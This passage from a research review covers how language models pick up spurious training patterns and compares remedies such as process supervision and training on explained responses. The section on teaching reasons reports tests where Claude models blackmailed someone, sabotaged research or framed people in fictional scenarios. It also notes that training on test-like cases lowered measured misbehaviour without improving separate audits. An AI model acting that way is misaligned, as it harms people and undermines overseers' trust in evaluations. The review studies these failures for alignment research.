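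Evidence from current models suggests that scale alone has not stopped models from learning spurious patterns. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all used the same supervised fine-tuning data, and all three learned its accidental patterns. For example, they gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and left out the usual introduction when a prompt contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but the results showed no clear trend with size. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some patterns in the 8-billion-parameter model and weakened others, but did not generally remove them.

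Murray and colleagues also found similar behaviour in commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered no to "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers used an automated search for failures, so their figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use. They couldn't inspect these models' training data to confirm the cause, and the models date from 2025.

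About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples rejected questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the rejections from the training data reduced this error, and so did adding questions with true premises. The models still rejected more than 90% of false premises. The added questions act like label-flipping edits, because the format stays the same while the truth of the premise and the right response change. Adding them required no minimal pairs or new loss term, but someone had to notice the pattern first.

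Models that also process images have a similar problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on such patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns absent from training, but lowered overall performance.

### Rewarding the steps

Another remedy is process supervision, which scores each reasoning step, whereas outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer. A shortcut that produces the right answer may not produce valid steps.

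*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on mathematics problems with altered rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 472 problems so that, for example, addition came before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. A model that has only memorised the usual order will get this wrong even though the prompt states the new order. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original and altered problems, averaged over five runs.

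| Model and supervision | Original rules | Altered rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, process | 69.9 | 58.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process | 81.1 | 73.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, process | 47.8 | 36.8 | 11.0 |

Process supervision added less than two points on the original problems, so an ordinary test would not have shown most of its benefit. Models trained with outcome supervision often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one.

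Under outcome supervision, the larger Qwen model scored 5.5 points higher than the smaller one on the altered problems, and beat it by more on the easier test. Chen and colleagues take the wider gap between the tests as a sign that scale doesn't solve the problem, but the gap widened while both scores rose.

They also prove a lower bound on error that does not depend on the amount of data. If a model relies on a shortcut that works for a share η of new problems, its expected loss is at least (1 − η)δ, where δ is the minimum loss on the remaining problems. More examples of the same kind do not change η. The proof assumes the model already relies on the shortcut, so it does not show that training will produce such a model.

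The experiment differs from most of those in earlier sections because the model learned the misleading habit in pretraining, not from a correlation in the fine-tuning data. Step-level supervision also needs ten judgements for a ten-step solution, while outcome supervision needs one, so the same labelling budget would cover many more problems with outcome supervision.

Outcome supervision can sometimes teach sound steps by itself. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model's written reasoning must contain information about the steps if three conditions hold: the model cannot predict the outcome before it reasons, its final predictions are accurate, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. An input shortcut breaks the first condition because it lets the model guess the outcome without examining the steps. So outcome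 supervision is weakest in the cases that counterfactual training is meant for.

Process supervision has its own faults. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that it can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) trains an agent to answer questions from a knowledge base. In that setting, process supervision meant imitating fixed sequences of actions, and outcome rewards were better at teaching the agent to recover from an error or an empty search result.

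### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the explanations in the training examples. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where the models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses the assistant behaved well and explained why. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%. The team repeated some of the measurements with each dataset cut to 8,000 conversations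 and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audits. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

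An explanation may work somewhat like a counterfactual edit, by identifying which feature of the situation should determine the response. A refusal without an explanation fits many rules, including one that applies only to scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this interpretation and had no condition with counterfactual pairs. A direct comparison could use pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether an action is authorised, and train one model on the right actions alone and another on the same actions with reasons.

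### How far the published tests reach

The next table summarises tests of the main methods from the preceding sections. Model sizes are the parameter counts of the models that were trained.

| Method | Largest model | Main tasks | Kind of shift | Tests by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited examples for classifiers and judges | 8 billion | Sentiment, inference, judging responses | Other datasets, edited texts | Several, with mixed results |
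| Balanced ties | 4 billion | Hotel choices, safe responses | Planted features | Follow-up by some of the same researchers |
| Reward-model methods | 27 billion | Ranking responses | Planted and natural features | RRM, by two teams |
| Consistency training | 27 billion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multiple-choice questions, jailbreaks | Added cues | Several |

There is evidence that models with up to 405 billion parameters learn spurious features, but most tests of the remedies used far smaller models. Even Murray and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 as their main test model.

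Most experiments also create the shift they test, by planting a word, reversing a correlation or adding a user's opinion. This makes the cause of a failure clear but gives little evidence of how often such shifts occur in practice. The clinical notes from different hospitals are one of the few examples of a natural shift. Most experiments also use English text. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on edits in several languages and found larger gains than from English edits alone. With translated edits, the difference was greatest for languages with less training data, such as Swahili.

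Independent tests have been most informative where their results conflicted with the original claims, as they did for human edits and invariant risk minimisation. RRM has fared better in comparisons in the Crome and CARP papers.

Evidence of use in deployed models is clearest for the rival approach of teaching models reasons and principles. Kutasov and colleagues state that Anthropic has applied their techniques for doing this, which do not include a counterfactual loss or paired edits, to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5. Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, but as an experiment, which doesn't establish that any released version received it.
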